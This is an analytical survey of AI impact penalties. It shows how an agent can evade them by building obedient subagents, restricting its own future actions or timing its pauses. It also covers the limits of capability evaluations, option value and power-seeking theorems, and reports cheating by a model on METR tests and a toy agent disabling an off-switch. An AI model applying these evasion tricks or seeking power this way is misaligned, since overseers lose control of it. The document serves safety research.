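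Armstrong's earlier post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), gives a less abstract example of power than a red button. It uses a world with glowing squares that permanently give any robot the ability to teleport. The red button is accessible only by teleporting, so the agent's attainable value rises as it gets closer to a glowing square. Under a heavy penalty, the agent zigzags down a long corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest square. But if it has the materials to build a subagent, the subagent walks straight into a glowing square and teleports to the blue button, and the penalty stays at zero. If the penalty counts only gains, the subagent can even take the agent apart. If it counts losses too, the subagent can commit itself to taking the agent to the red button whenever the agent asks, and the agent never asks. Turner replied that the main open problem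 left in impact measurement was how to stop an agent's measured power from drifting away from its real power.

### The agent gives away its legs

For the lower limit, Armstrong moves the red button to the side of the long corridor, 15 turns from the agent, so the baseline is *γ*¹⁵, or 0.860. The penalty now applies whenever the agent is more than 15 turns from the red button. The agent can take the long route to the blue button without a penalty, but not the direct route, which leads too far from the red button.

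Once again the agent can build a subagent and send it along the direct route. The agent itself is still 15 turns from the red button and has lost nothing, so this is not the same loophole. To test whether a subagent can help the agent become weaker without being penalized, Armstrong removes the subagent's legs, so the agent must give it the agent's own.

An agent without legs cannot walk to the red button, and an independent subagent cannot help it avoid the penalty. If the subagent does not step on the button within 15 turns, the agent's attainable value falls from 0.860 to 0 and the penalty applies in full. If the subagent steps on it in time, the agent's attainable value stays intact until then, but the button works only once, so nobody can earn the auxiliary reward afterwards and the penalty accumulates from then on.

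An obedient subagent can defeat the limit on weakness too. If the subagent takes orders, an agent that cannot move still has the ability to get the red button pressed, through the subagent. Its attainable value therefore stays high, which satisfies the lower limit. The agent then orders the subagent to walk past the red button to the blue one.

Under the absolute difference, the agent must neither gain nor lose ability. Suppose it could originally have reached the red button in eight turns, and it has given its only legs to the subagent. The subagent must stay within eight squares of the button, ready to press it if ordered, but must take exactly eight turns to do so. Armstrong compares this to keeping very little cash while carrying a bank card. As measured by the penalty, the agent has exactly its original ability, and the subagent is free to work on the task as long as it meets these conditions.

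The lower limit may still hold when the agent has a subagent, but protect less than a designer hoped. Naiff and Goel restate Armstrong's result in their 2023 review and add that gaining power weakens reachability penalties in a different way. A very powerful agent has so many available actions that it can do drastic things and still reach the states it could reach before. A robot that has taken over a glassworks can smash vases because it can always make replacements. So when the upper limit fails, the lower limit also becomes easier to satisfy.

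### Doing nothing, for ever

AUP uses the stepwise baseline, so if the agent's latest action was to do nothing, the actual world and the comparison world are the same and the penalty is zero. Once the agent has finished building its subagent, it can therefore do nothing forever and incur no further penalty. The subagent can then amass power or destroy the agent's options without triggering a penalty on either gains or losses. Neither limit holds here, so the imbalance between them disappears.

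Only building the subagent can still incur a penalty, and Armstrong gives a program for the subagent that avoids this penalty in the grid. The subagent does nothing for its first two turns and then does whatever the agent wants. The agent's best policy for reaching the red button is to walk straight there, and the two idle turns give it enough of a head start that the subagent can't block it. The agent's attainable value is therefore the same before and after it switches the subagent on.

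Full AUP helps somewhat by simulating a stretch of inaction after each choice. It now judges the building step by comparing a world with a subagent to a world without one, with the agent idle in both. Since the agent will really be idle too, the subagent cannot tell the simulated future from the real one, and it has to keep the agent's attainable value near the baseline in both. Armstrong says this amounts to an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the subagent. The lower limit works again, but the upper limit is as easy to evade as before. If the simulation uses any policy other than the one the agent will really follow, the subagent can restrain itself whenever the agent follows the simulated policy and act freely otherwise.

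The inequality for upper limits shows that AUP with an inaction baseline also has the subagent problem, although the subagent has to satisfy more conditions than under the stepwise baseline. Krakovna, replying to an earlier version of the argument, had expected the inaction baseline to avoid the problem and wondered whether the stepwise baseline was entirely responsible for it.

### Restrictions without a subagent

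Building a subagent is one example of a simpler method, in which the agent lowers the penalty by restricting its own future actions. This works because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. In the grid with the red button near the short corridor, suppose the agent can lock its legs so that it cannot turn while walking. It can then walk straight down the corridor and past the red button. Its attainable value does not rise, because it could not turn aside to press the button.

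I think this is where the asymmetry really comes from.

Attainable value is a maximum over the available policies, so removing policies can lower it but cannot raise it. An agent can therefore cancel a measured gain by ruling out a few policies that it was never going to use. To cancel a measured loss, it would have to find a policy that actually achieves the auxiliary goal, and then it would not have lost the ability.

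Such restrictions can really limit an agent. A robot that has permanently locked its own steering cannot reach the red button, and people nearby may be safer for it. Selective restrictions are the problem, because they block the auxiliary goals and leave everything else open. In Armstrong's extreme case, the agent is sealed in a box inside its own subagent. The subagent is committed to obeying the agent in certain circumstances that will never arise, but is otherwise the same agent with a smaller penalty. Naiff and Goel note that the agent could also persuade a person to act for it instead of using a machine.

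It is less clear how easily a real system could do this. A program built on a neural network can copy itself by copying its parameters, but an exact copy would have the same dispositions. To make a copy that kept the skills but lacked the restraint, the agent would probably have to train it, and would then face the same difficulty its own designers faced in getting a machine to do what they wanted. On the other hand, the boulder example shows that a subagent need not be clever. Armstrong's evidence is a proof and hand-built examples, and no one seems to have published a follow-up experiment with a learning agent.

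### Penalizing the agent's own goal

Turner responded in February 2020 with a different penalty, based on what Turner calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture. Under this conjecture, when a badly chosen goal makes a catastrophic policy optimal, the usual reason is that gaining power helps to achieve the goal. One supporting claim is that people's long-run prospects remain reasonably good as long as they keep control of the future. The other is that an agent normally has a reason to take that control away only if doing so gives it more power to achieve its own goal. If both are right, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe, and the designer does not need to describe what people value.

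Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true and, if it is true, an 85% chance that the idea of "achieve the goal without gaining power" would prevent catastrophe. Turner gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula would be enough. Turner's theorems about optimal policies and power provide part of the support, but Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. Krakovna objected more directly, with the example of an AI system that designs new viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape. The pandemic could kill almost everyone without making the system any better at designing viruses. A penalty on the system's power would then apply to reading biology textbooks but not to the pandemic.

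The starting point for the new formula is AUP with one auxiliary goal:

penalty = *λ* · |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, do nothing)| / *Q*(*s*, do nothing)

where *λ* is the weight. If the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, this seems to measure power quite well. But an agent could build a device that watches for attempts to pursue survival and holds the agent to its original level whenever it sees one. Its measured power would stay flat while its power to do other things grew.

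Turner's main change is to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. The agent wants power in order to do better at its task, so it cannot get what it wants from a gain in power without also becoming better at the thing the penalty measures. The argument uses a simple inequality. Let *V*(*s*) be the agent's attainable value on the task alone, and *V*ₚ(*s*) its attainable value once the formula has subtracted the penalty. Because a penalty can only take reward away,

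*V*(*s*) ≥ *V*ₚ(*s*) in every state *s*

If the designer keeps *V* from growing, *V*ₚ cannot grow beyond *V*. The agent's task and an unrelated auxiliary goal have no such relation.

Three further changes follow. *Q* includes the reward for the present step, so the formula would charge the agent for simply earning reward. Turner therefore compares only the attainable values of the states that follow. As Evan Hubinger pointed out, this is safe only if grabbing whatever reward is available in a single step is safe. The scale also changes. A very capable agent may already be close to the highest possible value, so even a dangerous increase in its power can look tiny. Turner divides by the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. And the formula drops the charge for losses, because an agent working on its task has little reason to make itself worse at it, and cautious plans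 often involve giving up some ability. The result is

penalty = *λ* · max(*V*(after *a*) − *V*(after doing nothing), 0) / (*V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, do nothing))

where *V*(after *a*) is the expected attainable value in the next state. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already optimal and the agent does nothing.

Suppose that doing nothing leaves an agent with an attainable value of 99, and that seizing a data centre, its best move, raises this to 99.5. Leaving discounting aside, the old scale gives 0.5/99, or about 0.005, and the new one gives 0.5/0.5 = 1. The new formula penalises only gains, the reverse of relative reachability, so it no longer stops the agent from destroying options that its task does not need.

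Turner tested the new penalty formula on the off-switch level, where the version of AUP without a model had disabled the switch at every weight up to 1. With the new formula, the agent disabled it only at weights up to 0.125. The agent was also no longer penalized for finishing the level, which had been the main source of the penalty under the old formula.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 at a goal some steps away. Each step closer multiplies *V* by 1/*γ*, so the numerator is *V*/*γ* − *V* and the denominator is *V* − *γV*. Their ratio is 1/*γ*, which is close to 1, so every step towards the goal incurs a penalty of about *λ*, whether or not there is a switch in the way. At a weight of 0.125, the penalty for eight such steps is about equal to the reward. A route of roughly that length would explain the threshold that Turner found. So the agent may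 have left the switch alone because the reward no longer justified the penalty for walking to the goal, and the same weight might have kept it from setting out in a room without a switch.

Krakovna and Rohin Shah suspected something similar on general grounds. If the penalty and the task both refer to the same goal, they directly oppose each other, and the agent may either optimise the task despite the penalty or do nothing, depending on the penalty's weight. Krakovna proposed a test in which the agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so and also take over the world, or do nothing. With a good penalty, there would be some weight at which the agent only put the strawberry on the plate. Krakovna expected that changing the weight of this penalty would just switch the agent between the other two outcomes.

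Shah also doubted that pursuing a goal without becoming more able to achieve it is a meaningful idea. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who has to make paperclips this month but may not upgrade the machines or expand production. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy better steel or make the workers stay longer. Turner thought these were good questions but did not settle them. Turner accepted that the formula would do badly in settings such as SafeLife, where the concern is damage to green patterns and there is nobody for the agent to gain power over.

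### A subagent that arrives on time

The new formula still uses a stepwise comparison, and Armstrong found a way through it, using a point first made by a reader called Ofer. The penalty vanishes whenever the agent does nothing, so the agent needs only to build a subagent without paying and then stop acting. Suppose the work takes *N* turns and is close to the best thing the agent could do for its task. The agent writes this rule into the subagent's program:

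- If construction finishes on turn *N*, hold the agent back for one turn, and then pursue the task at full power.
- If construction finishes on turn *N* + 1, pursue the task at full power immediately.

At each turn the formula compares carrying on with pausing once. If the agent carries on, the subagent is ready on turn *N* but wastes a turn, whereas if the agent pauses, the subagent is ready a turn later and wastes none. Full-power work starts at the same time in both cases, so the attainable values are equal and the numerator is zero. With *N* = 3, the work starts after turn 4 either way. The agent never pauses, and it incurs no penalty for building the subagent or afterwards.

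The subagent's one-turn delay only serves to make pausing appear to incur no penalty. Turner answered that this exposes a flaw in how the formula measures inaction, not in the underlying idea, and noted that earlier problems announced as fatal to AUP had turned out to be fixable design choices. Turner conceded that this problem had remained after every other improvement to the formula, which was some evidence that it was harder than the rest. Armstrong replied that the root problem was the agent's freedom to add arbitrary restrictions to its own future actions, which lets it redefine *V*. Turner largely agreed, and wondered whether some design would leave the agent with no reason to do so.

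Giving the own-goal penalty an inaction baseline might close the gap, but it would also restrict ordinary progress on the task. With that baseline, the bound on deeds from Armstrong's proof would limit progress on the task, which is what a runaway subagent would be making. But an agent halfway to the blue button is also closer than one that never set out, so its attainable value on the task is higher and it is penalized for the difference.

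### Penalizing deeds

If a subagent reduces the upper limit to a restriction on deeds, a designer could penalize deeds from the start. The proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to track billions of coarse facts about the world, which Armstrong calls "twenty billion questions", does this. Naiff and Goel write each fact as a feature *φ*ᵢ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and give as one possible penalty

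the expected value of the largest |*φ*ᵢ(*s*) − *φ*ᵢ(*b*)|

where *s* is the actual state and *b* the baseline state. The formula contains no maximum over policies and no reference to the agent. If the air pressure in Dhaka changes, the charge is the same whether the agent, its subagent or a person it persuaded caused the change. Under an inaction baseline, a subagent therefore gains the agent nothing. The agent might like to send one somewhere too remote to affect any of the facts, but it would have the same reason to go there itself. Under a stepwise baseline the penalty fails like the others, because an idle agent is always in its own comparison state.

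The drawback is that nothing in the formula limits ability. An agent can build a subagent, or acquire a great deal of power, without penalty until one of the listed facts changes. Armstrong and Levinstein meant to choose the facts so that any serious expansion would change some of them. The auxiliary goals in AUP have no such purpose, and Armstrong thought a subagent could probably become very powerful without noticeably affecting them. So the restriction on actions that remains after a subagent defeats AUP is probably weaker than one a designer would write deliberately. Naiff and Goel expect growing power to undermine twenty billion questions too, but less than it undermines reachability penalties.

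A list of facts also requires someone to decide which facts matter. Turner had valued AUP largely because it seemed to avoid that decision. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be useful unless it takes some account of human values, and credited the point to Shah. Naiff and Goel suggest asking people to rate the impact of outcomes and training a separate model on their answers, but warn that an agent might learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

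Interest in the programme had faded by then. Another researcher who had worked on impact measures, discussing Turner's retrospective *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, agreed that the measures were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion, and had also moved on to other work. Turner has since added a warning to the posts that set out the conjecture and the own-goal penalty. Those posts treat a reward function as a statement of what the agent wants, which Turner now considers a serious misconception, because in training a reward mostly determines how each experience changes the system. Armstrong turned to how an AI system's concepts should carry over when its model of the world changes. Naiff and Goel apply that question to low impact, since an agent's measure of impact may drift away from what people mean by the word as the agent learns more.

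## Is it harder to show that an agent cannot do something than that it can?

Armstrong's subagent argument assumes that the penalty uses the agent's true attainable value. Nobody can calculate that value outside a toy world, so the designer has to estimate it, usually by searching for good plans. Such a search tends to underestimate the value, which undermines an upper limit on what the agent can attain much more than a lower limit.

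### Twelve, ten and nine

Attainable value is a maximum over all policies, so for any single policy *π*,

*V*(*s*; *G*) ≥ the value that *π* achieves on *G* from *s*

One good plan therefore proves an ability. If somebody finds a plan worth 9, the attainable value is at least 9. To prove that it is at most 10, somebody has to show that every policy scores 10 or less, including policies that nobody has thought of. A search tries some policies and reports the best score it finds, *E*(*s*). The best of some policies can't beat the best of all of them, so *E*(*s*) ≤ *V*(*s*). The estimate is a lower bound, a number that the true value must equal or exceed. (A bound is a fact about a quantity, whereas a limit is a rule for the agent.)

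Suppose the true ability *V* is 12, the limit is 10 and the search reports an estimate *E* of 9. If 10 is a lower limit, the agent is obeying it but the estimate shows a breach, and this false alarm leads to some unnecessary caution. If 10 is an upper limit, the agent has exceeded it by 2 but the estimate shows no breach. A low estimate can never hide a breach of a lower limit, because if *V* is below 10 then *E* is too, but it can hide an upper-limit breach of any size.

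Two of these steps need qualification. In a world with randomness, one success may be luck. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed if it tried. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, therefore runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. Repeating tasks is a fairly easy way to deal with luck, but it does much less to reveal a method that the model never tried.

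The other weak step is the claim that estimates are too low. This holds when the score comes from a plan that somebody has carried out or simulated correctly. But many agents learn their value estimates, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If ten plans are each worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, the highest estimate will be 12 in all but about one case in a thousand. AUP needs learned values in a world as large as SafeLife, so its estimates there could be too high or too low.

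### Two estimates from the same search

The best objection to the argument is that an impact penalty never uses one estimate alone. It subtracts one from another, and if the same search produced both, the errors may cancel. Let *m*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − *E*(*s*) be the amount the search misses in state *s*. Then

*E*(*s*) − *E*(*b*) = [*V*(*s*) − *V*(*b*)] − [*m*(*s*) − *m*(*b*)]

If the search underestimates every value by 3, true values of 12 and 10 become 9 and 7, and the measured gain is still 2. If it finds three-quarters of every value, they become 9 and 7.5, and the measured gain shrinks to 1.5. AUP happens to correct this shrinkage because it divides the gain by the value of doing nothing, and 1.5/7.5 equals 2/10.

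The errors don't cancel when the agent's new ability is harder to find than its old ones. Suppose a robot gains access to a terminal that controls the building, but using it takes forty commands in the right order and the search covers only ten steps. The true value rises from 10 to 12 while the estimate stays at 9, so even a penalty on the absolute difference is zero.

But if the robot later loses the terminal, its true ability falls by 2, and the search misses that as well. If the same search measures both states, the measured change from *b* to *s* is always the negative of the measured change from *s* to *b*, so any gain it misses in one direction is a loss it would miss in the other. Search error by itself therefore favours neither limit when the penalty is on differences, and the case of 12, 10 and 9 applies in full only where the designer fixes the limit in advance.

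Familiarity could still make losses easier to detect than gains. An agent has usually had practice in circumstances close to its baseline, so a loss tends to break plans that its search has already found, such as displaying flowers in the vase, whereas a gain tends to open up plans that the search has never tried. This is a plausible claim about how agents learn, but it is not a theorem.

An ability the agent cannot find is harmless, because the agent cannot use it, but only until the agent searches harder. A stepwise baseline applies the penalty for the terminal only once, as it does for the bucket, so if the robot works out the forty commands a week later, the gain remains unpenalized.

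The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured something close to *m*(*s*) in language models. Its testers cap the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, that an agent may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports the effect of raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million. Under the lower cap, one recent model could complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes, with 80% reliability. Under the higher cap, that length rose to about 4 hours. For frontier models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Older models gained less, so the estimated rate of progress over the past year was about 60% faster under the higher cap.

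Giving both models the same budget therefore did not make the errors cancel. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the hardest tasks first, and these are the ones that distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), earlier work by AISI with the security company Irregular, found that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because it had little way of checking its own answers. This evidence applies to impact penalties only by analogy, because AISI compared different models, whereas an impact penalty compares one agent in two situations.

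### What capability tests can rule out

Most recent official assessments agree with the basic argument. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that the worst behaviour found in testing is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that finding no risks through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures, does not imply that the risks are low. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues formally that behavioural tests can establish a minimum for the distinctions a system can draw, but not a maximum unless the system cooperates.

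METR's practice is the main counterexample. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what the model could do in the real world, because agents had improved fairly smoothly and rarely did as well in real settings as on benchmarks. This approach doesn't require searching every plan. If a model fails at a tidy, well-specified version of a job, it will probably fail at the messy version too. The inference does require that the model perform as well as it can on the tests, and METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities or trained the model in ways that would make the results misleading.

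Showing that an agent cannot do something also requires tests that it fails, and these have been running out. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed over 80% of METR's tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time, at 12 hours, with an upper confidence bound of 60 hours. Opus 4.6 had also reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to rule out a higher danger level for earlier models, so Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. Two later models also passed nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's hacking suite, and AISI attributed the models' large upper error bars to this.

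By June 2026 the gap between the lower and upper bounds had become very large. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Excluding those attempts, METR estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The lower bound is about a fifth of the estimate, while the upper bound is about 160 times the estimate. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

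The cheating also shows that a lower bound on ability can be wrong, because a success proves an ability only if the tester has correctly identified what the model succeeded at. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheats were counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that models can inflate their scores on multiple-choice tests by using shortcuts.

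*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) favours a few realistic trials, with a person on hand to clear obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, to find the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve. The phrase can mislead here, because these trials raise the lower bound on ability by finding a better plan, and a still better one may exist.

### Penalising influence itself

An alternative is to leave out the list of goals and penalise channel-capacity empowerment, the idea that Amodei and colleagues considered and found flawed. Its formula is

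empowerment(*s*) = the maximum, over all ways of choosing the actions at random, of *I*(actions; future state)

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the future state provides about the actions. In a world without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different future states the agent can bring about. Researchers more often reward empowerment than penalize it, and Amodei and colleagues note that rewarding it can lead agents to avoid walls and pick up keys. Penalizing it would discourage a robot from collecting every key in the building.

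The arithmetic also explains the three failures, because the measure counts how many outcomes the agent can choose between but gives no weight to how much they differ. The button that blacks out a million houses scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the same as the switch on a desk lamp. If the agent has four possible moves at each step and the bystander writes down the next ten, the notebook can end up in 4¹⁰ states, about a million, which scores 20 bits. The penalty for being watched is therefore twenty times the penalty for controlling the blackout.

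The third failure, in which the agent smashes the vase to get rid of an option worth 1 bit, happens because there is no lower limit, so losing the option lowers the penalty. Penalising the absolute difference from a baseline would remove that incentive, but the failures involving the button and the notebook would remain.

Because empowerment is a maximum, a search for it also tends to fall short. Information theory does offer a way to prove a ceiling, however. Take any guess *q* about how often each future state will occur. Then

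empowerment(*s*) ≤ the maximum, over every sequence of actions *a*, of *D*(*P*(future | *a*) ‖ *q*)

where *D* is relative entropy, a measure in bits of how far the real consequences of *a* depart from the guess. A poor guess gives a loose ceiling but never a false one. For the power button, guessing that each future occurs half the time gives exactly 1 bit. So an upper bound on a maximum isn't impossible in principle. The difficulty is that the formula needs the consequences of every sequence of actions, which a designer can list for a gridworld but not for an office. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, who apply a related measure to people affected by an AI assistant, note that exact calculation is intractable in high-dimensional environments.

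### Influence in language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces an estimator that works on text. It drops the maximum from the definition of empowerment and measures "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the agent's next action and a later state under the policy the agent actually follows. This can be measured from transcripts, but it does not put an upper bound on what the agent could do. If an agent always leaves the power button alone, its action carries no information and its effective empowerment is zero, even though it could press the button at any time.

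The estimator trains two scoring functions. One scores how well a later observation fits the current one, and the other also takes the agent's action into account. If the action improves the fit, it probably influenced what followed. Each training objective is a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Song and colleagues show that a shared term cancels in the subtraction, leaving a residual error that disappears only with unlimited comparison samples and perfect training. Some of their averages were negative, which true mutual information never is. Even so, in two small text games where they could compute effective empowerment directly, the estimates and the computed values ranked states similarly, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

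In those games they also calculated the true maximum. The agents' effective empowerment fell further below it as the number of boxes or disks grew. The unused part of an agent's influence therefore varied, so a designer could not subtract it as a constant.

High scores can mislead too. In a simulated customer-service job for a shop, where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, smaller models scored higher on the measure because they invented invalid commands and received varied error messages. These messages reflected the agent's actions but gave it no useful control. Song and colleagues add that the measure does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about power.

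It did detect one clear gain in access. The researchers removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and left the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 for invalid ones, although nobody had specified that logging in mattered. A monitor could use such a jump as an alarm without a prior list of dangerous actions, but only if the agent takes the step. GPT-4o-mini never logged in, so its transcripts don't show what it could have done with the password.

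## Do arguments for keeping options open also favour gathering more of them?

Even a penalty that captured every gain in ability would have to counter the agent's own reasons for seeking that gain. One such reason is option value, the extra value of a choice that keeps later choices open while the decision-maker is still learning. Option value also favours acquiring new options, although economists developed the idea as an argument for restraint and designers of cautious AI systems use it that way. How strongly it favours acquiring them depends mostly on what the agent must give up to get them and who will use them.

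### A valley that might be worth keeping

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the irreversible development of wild land whose value nobody yet knows. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. As an invented example, suppose a dam is worth 10 if a government builds it now and 9 if it builds it in the next period. Leaving the valley wild will prove to be worth either 16 or 0, with equal probability.

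| Plan | If the wild valley proves worth 16 | If it proves worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Preserve in either case | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, learn the answer, then choose | 16 | 9 | 12.5 |

If the government will never learn what the valley is worth, it should build now, which yields 10, rather than keep the valley, which yields 8 on average. If it will find out by the next period, it should wait, because waiting yields 12.5 on average. Waiting without learning anything would lead it to build late and get 9, so the information is worth 3.5. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and learning. If the government could remove the dam at no cost, it would build at once and restore the valley only if the valley proved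 worth 16, for an average of 13. The case for waiting doesn't depend on risk aversion, since it rests on averages alone.

The argument for waiting also assumes that the government will learn the answer whatever it does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. Suppose instead that the government can find out only by flooding a tenth of the valley, and that all the values scale with area. The trial is worth 1 and the remaining nine-tenths are worth 0.9 × 12.5 = 11.25, so the total is 12.25. Waiting without a trial yields only 9. The cautious plan now includes an irreversible act, because the government, like an agent that learns by experiment, can learn only by acting.

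### Keeping and acquiring have the same price

In the first version of the example, the right to wait is worth 12.5 − 10 = 2.5. A government that has this right should not sell it for less than 2.5, and one whose predecessor signed a contract to build immediately should pay up to 2.5 to get out of it. The amount is the same in both cases because the calculation compares two sets of plans, regardless of which set the government starts with.

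The general result concerns menus, the sets of options from which someone will choose later. Tjalling Koopmans discussed the preference for flexible menus in 1964, and Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave it a formal theory. The central assumption is that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. In the compact form that Sadowski gives, the value of a menu *A* is

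*V*(*A*) = the sum, over possible future tastes *s*, of *μ*(*s*) · (the maximum of *uₛ*(*x*) over the options *x* in *A*)

where *uₛ*(*x*) is the worth of option *x* to someone with taste *s*, and *μ*(*s*) is the weight on that taste. If someone adds an option to *A*, each maximum either rises or stays the same, so the total cannot fall. For an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, a free option is never bad.

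Spare options are valuable only when an agent is uncertain about what it will want. If it knows exactly, only the best option matters. This is awkward for designers who want uncertainty about its goal to make an agent careful. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes side-effect avoidance as a game in which a person tells the AI its objective only after it has started to act. The AI's best strategy is to maximise its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives, which is the menu formula with objectives in place of tastes. An agent that follows this strategy avoids breaking a vase in case the objective involves flowers, but it also brings the bucket of water into the server room in case the objective involves washing the floor.

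Keeping options open can be hard to distinguish from gathering more of them. When the agent with three coins receives a one-time offer of two more, it can end up with either three or five until the offer lapses. If it declines, it can end up only with three, so declining removes an option, just as breaking the vase does. An impact penalty counts accepting as a gain only because its baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing and the offer lapses. Option value uses no such baseline and ranks the futures that are still open, so an agent that only tries to keep its options open will take the coins.

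An agent still has more reason to protect the options it has than to add another of the same kind. Suppose that each option is equally likely to prove worth any amount between 0 and 1, and that the agent will pick the best once it knows. With *k* options, the best is worth *k*/(*k* + 1) on average: 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. An agent with two options loses 1/6 if one disappears but gains only 1/12 if it finds a third. With 99 options, one more is worth about 0.0001, so a tiny drawback is enough to stop the agent collecting it. These shrinking gains are less reassuring when the agent can acquire money or computing power, which can improve thousands of options at once. And if a few rare options are worth vastly more than the rest, the value of searching for more of them falls slowly.

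### What extra options cost

Gaining options usually takes time or other resources. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with most people's aims, yet few people try to become one, because they would probably fail and would rather spend the time on other things. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to start a research programme to improve its own mind, because that would delay the milk.

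Large menus also take effort to choose from. Ortoleva describes a customer who prefers a phone company with six calling plans to one with three, but also to one with forty, because they don't want to have to work out which of the forty is best. This effort probably matters less to a fast machine than to a person, though Gallow warns against assuming that drawbacks shrink as intelligence rises. Something is a drawback only if the agent doesn't want it, so estimating an agent's drawbacks also means assuming something about its goals.

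Timing can also favour restraint. Suppose a tool costs 3, which the agent cannot recover, and is equally likely to prove worth 10 or 0. Buying it now yields 5 − 3 = 2 on average. If the agent can wait until it knows the tool's worth, it will buy only if the tool is worth 10, which yields half of 10 − 3, or 3.5, on average. Option value then favours waiting, because unspent money also keeps options open. Investment theorists reached this conclusion about firms facing expenses they cannot recover, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how it relates to the argument about wild land. But if the tool will be gone before the agent learns its worth, waiting yields nothing and the agent should buy now. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose rivals may take a resource first, or whose overseer may soon block access to it.

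Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out when an agent will give something up or take a risk to gain more options. He represents a position by the set of lotteries it offers, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it, and may give something up to get it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as it roughly does when the agent gains an all-purpose resource such as money, then any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept at least a small risk to get it. For example, if the agent's present position is worth 0.6, the more powerful one is worth 0.9, and a failed attempt is worth 0, the agent should try when the chance of failure is below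 a third.

Tarsney's argument also applies to information. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so it loses no lotteries and may gain some. An agent can gather options this way by mild means, such as looking things up, or by more drastic ones, such as breaking into a file store.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues set out to show that such incentives hold for most goals, without knowing which goal an agent has. Their measure of power adjusts average attainable value in two ways:

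power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · the average, over goals *G*, of [*V*(*s*; *G*) − *G*(*s*)]

Subtracting *G*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the measure finite as *γ* approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3.

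These theorems use "most" in an unusual sense, to mean at least half of the ways to rearrange a goal's rewards among states, ignoring ties. Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good, or go through a door and settle in one of two rooms. A goal can assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three end states in six ways. A patient agent wants the state worth 3, which is the off state in two of the six assignments and one of the rooms in the other four. If there are 999 rooms and every reward is different, the off state is best in only one assignment in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove a general result for any reward function. If one part of the environment contains a copy of the end states in another, plus some extra ones, then at least half of the rearrangements that favour one of the two parts favour the larger one.

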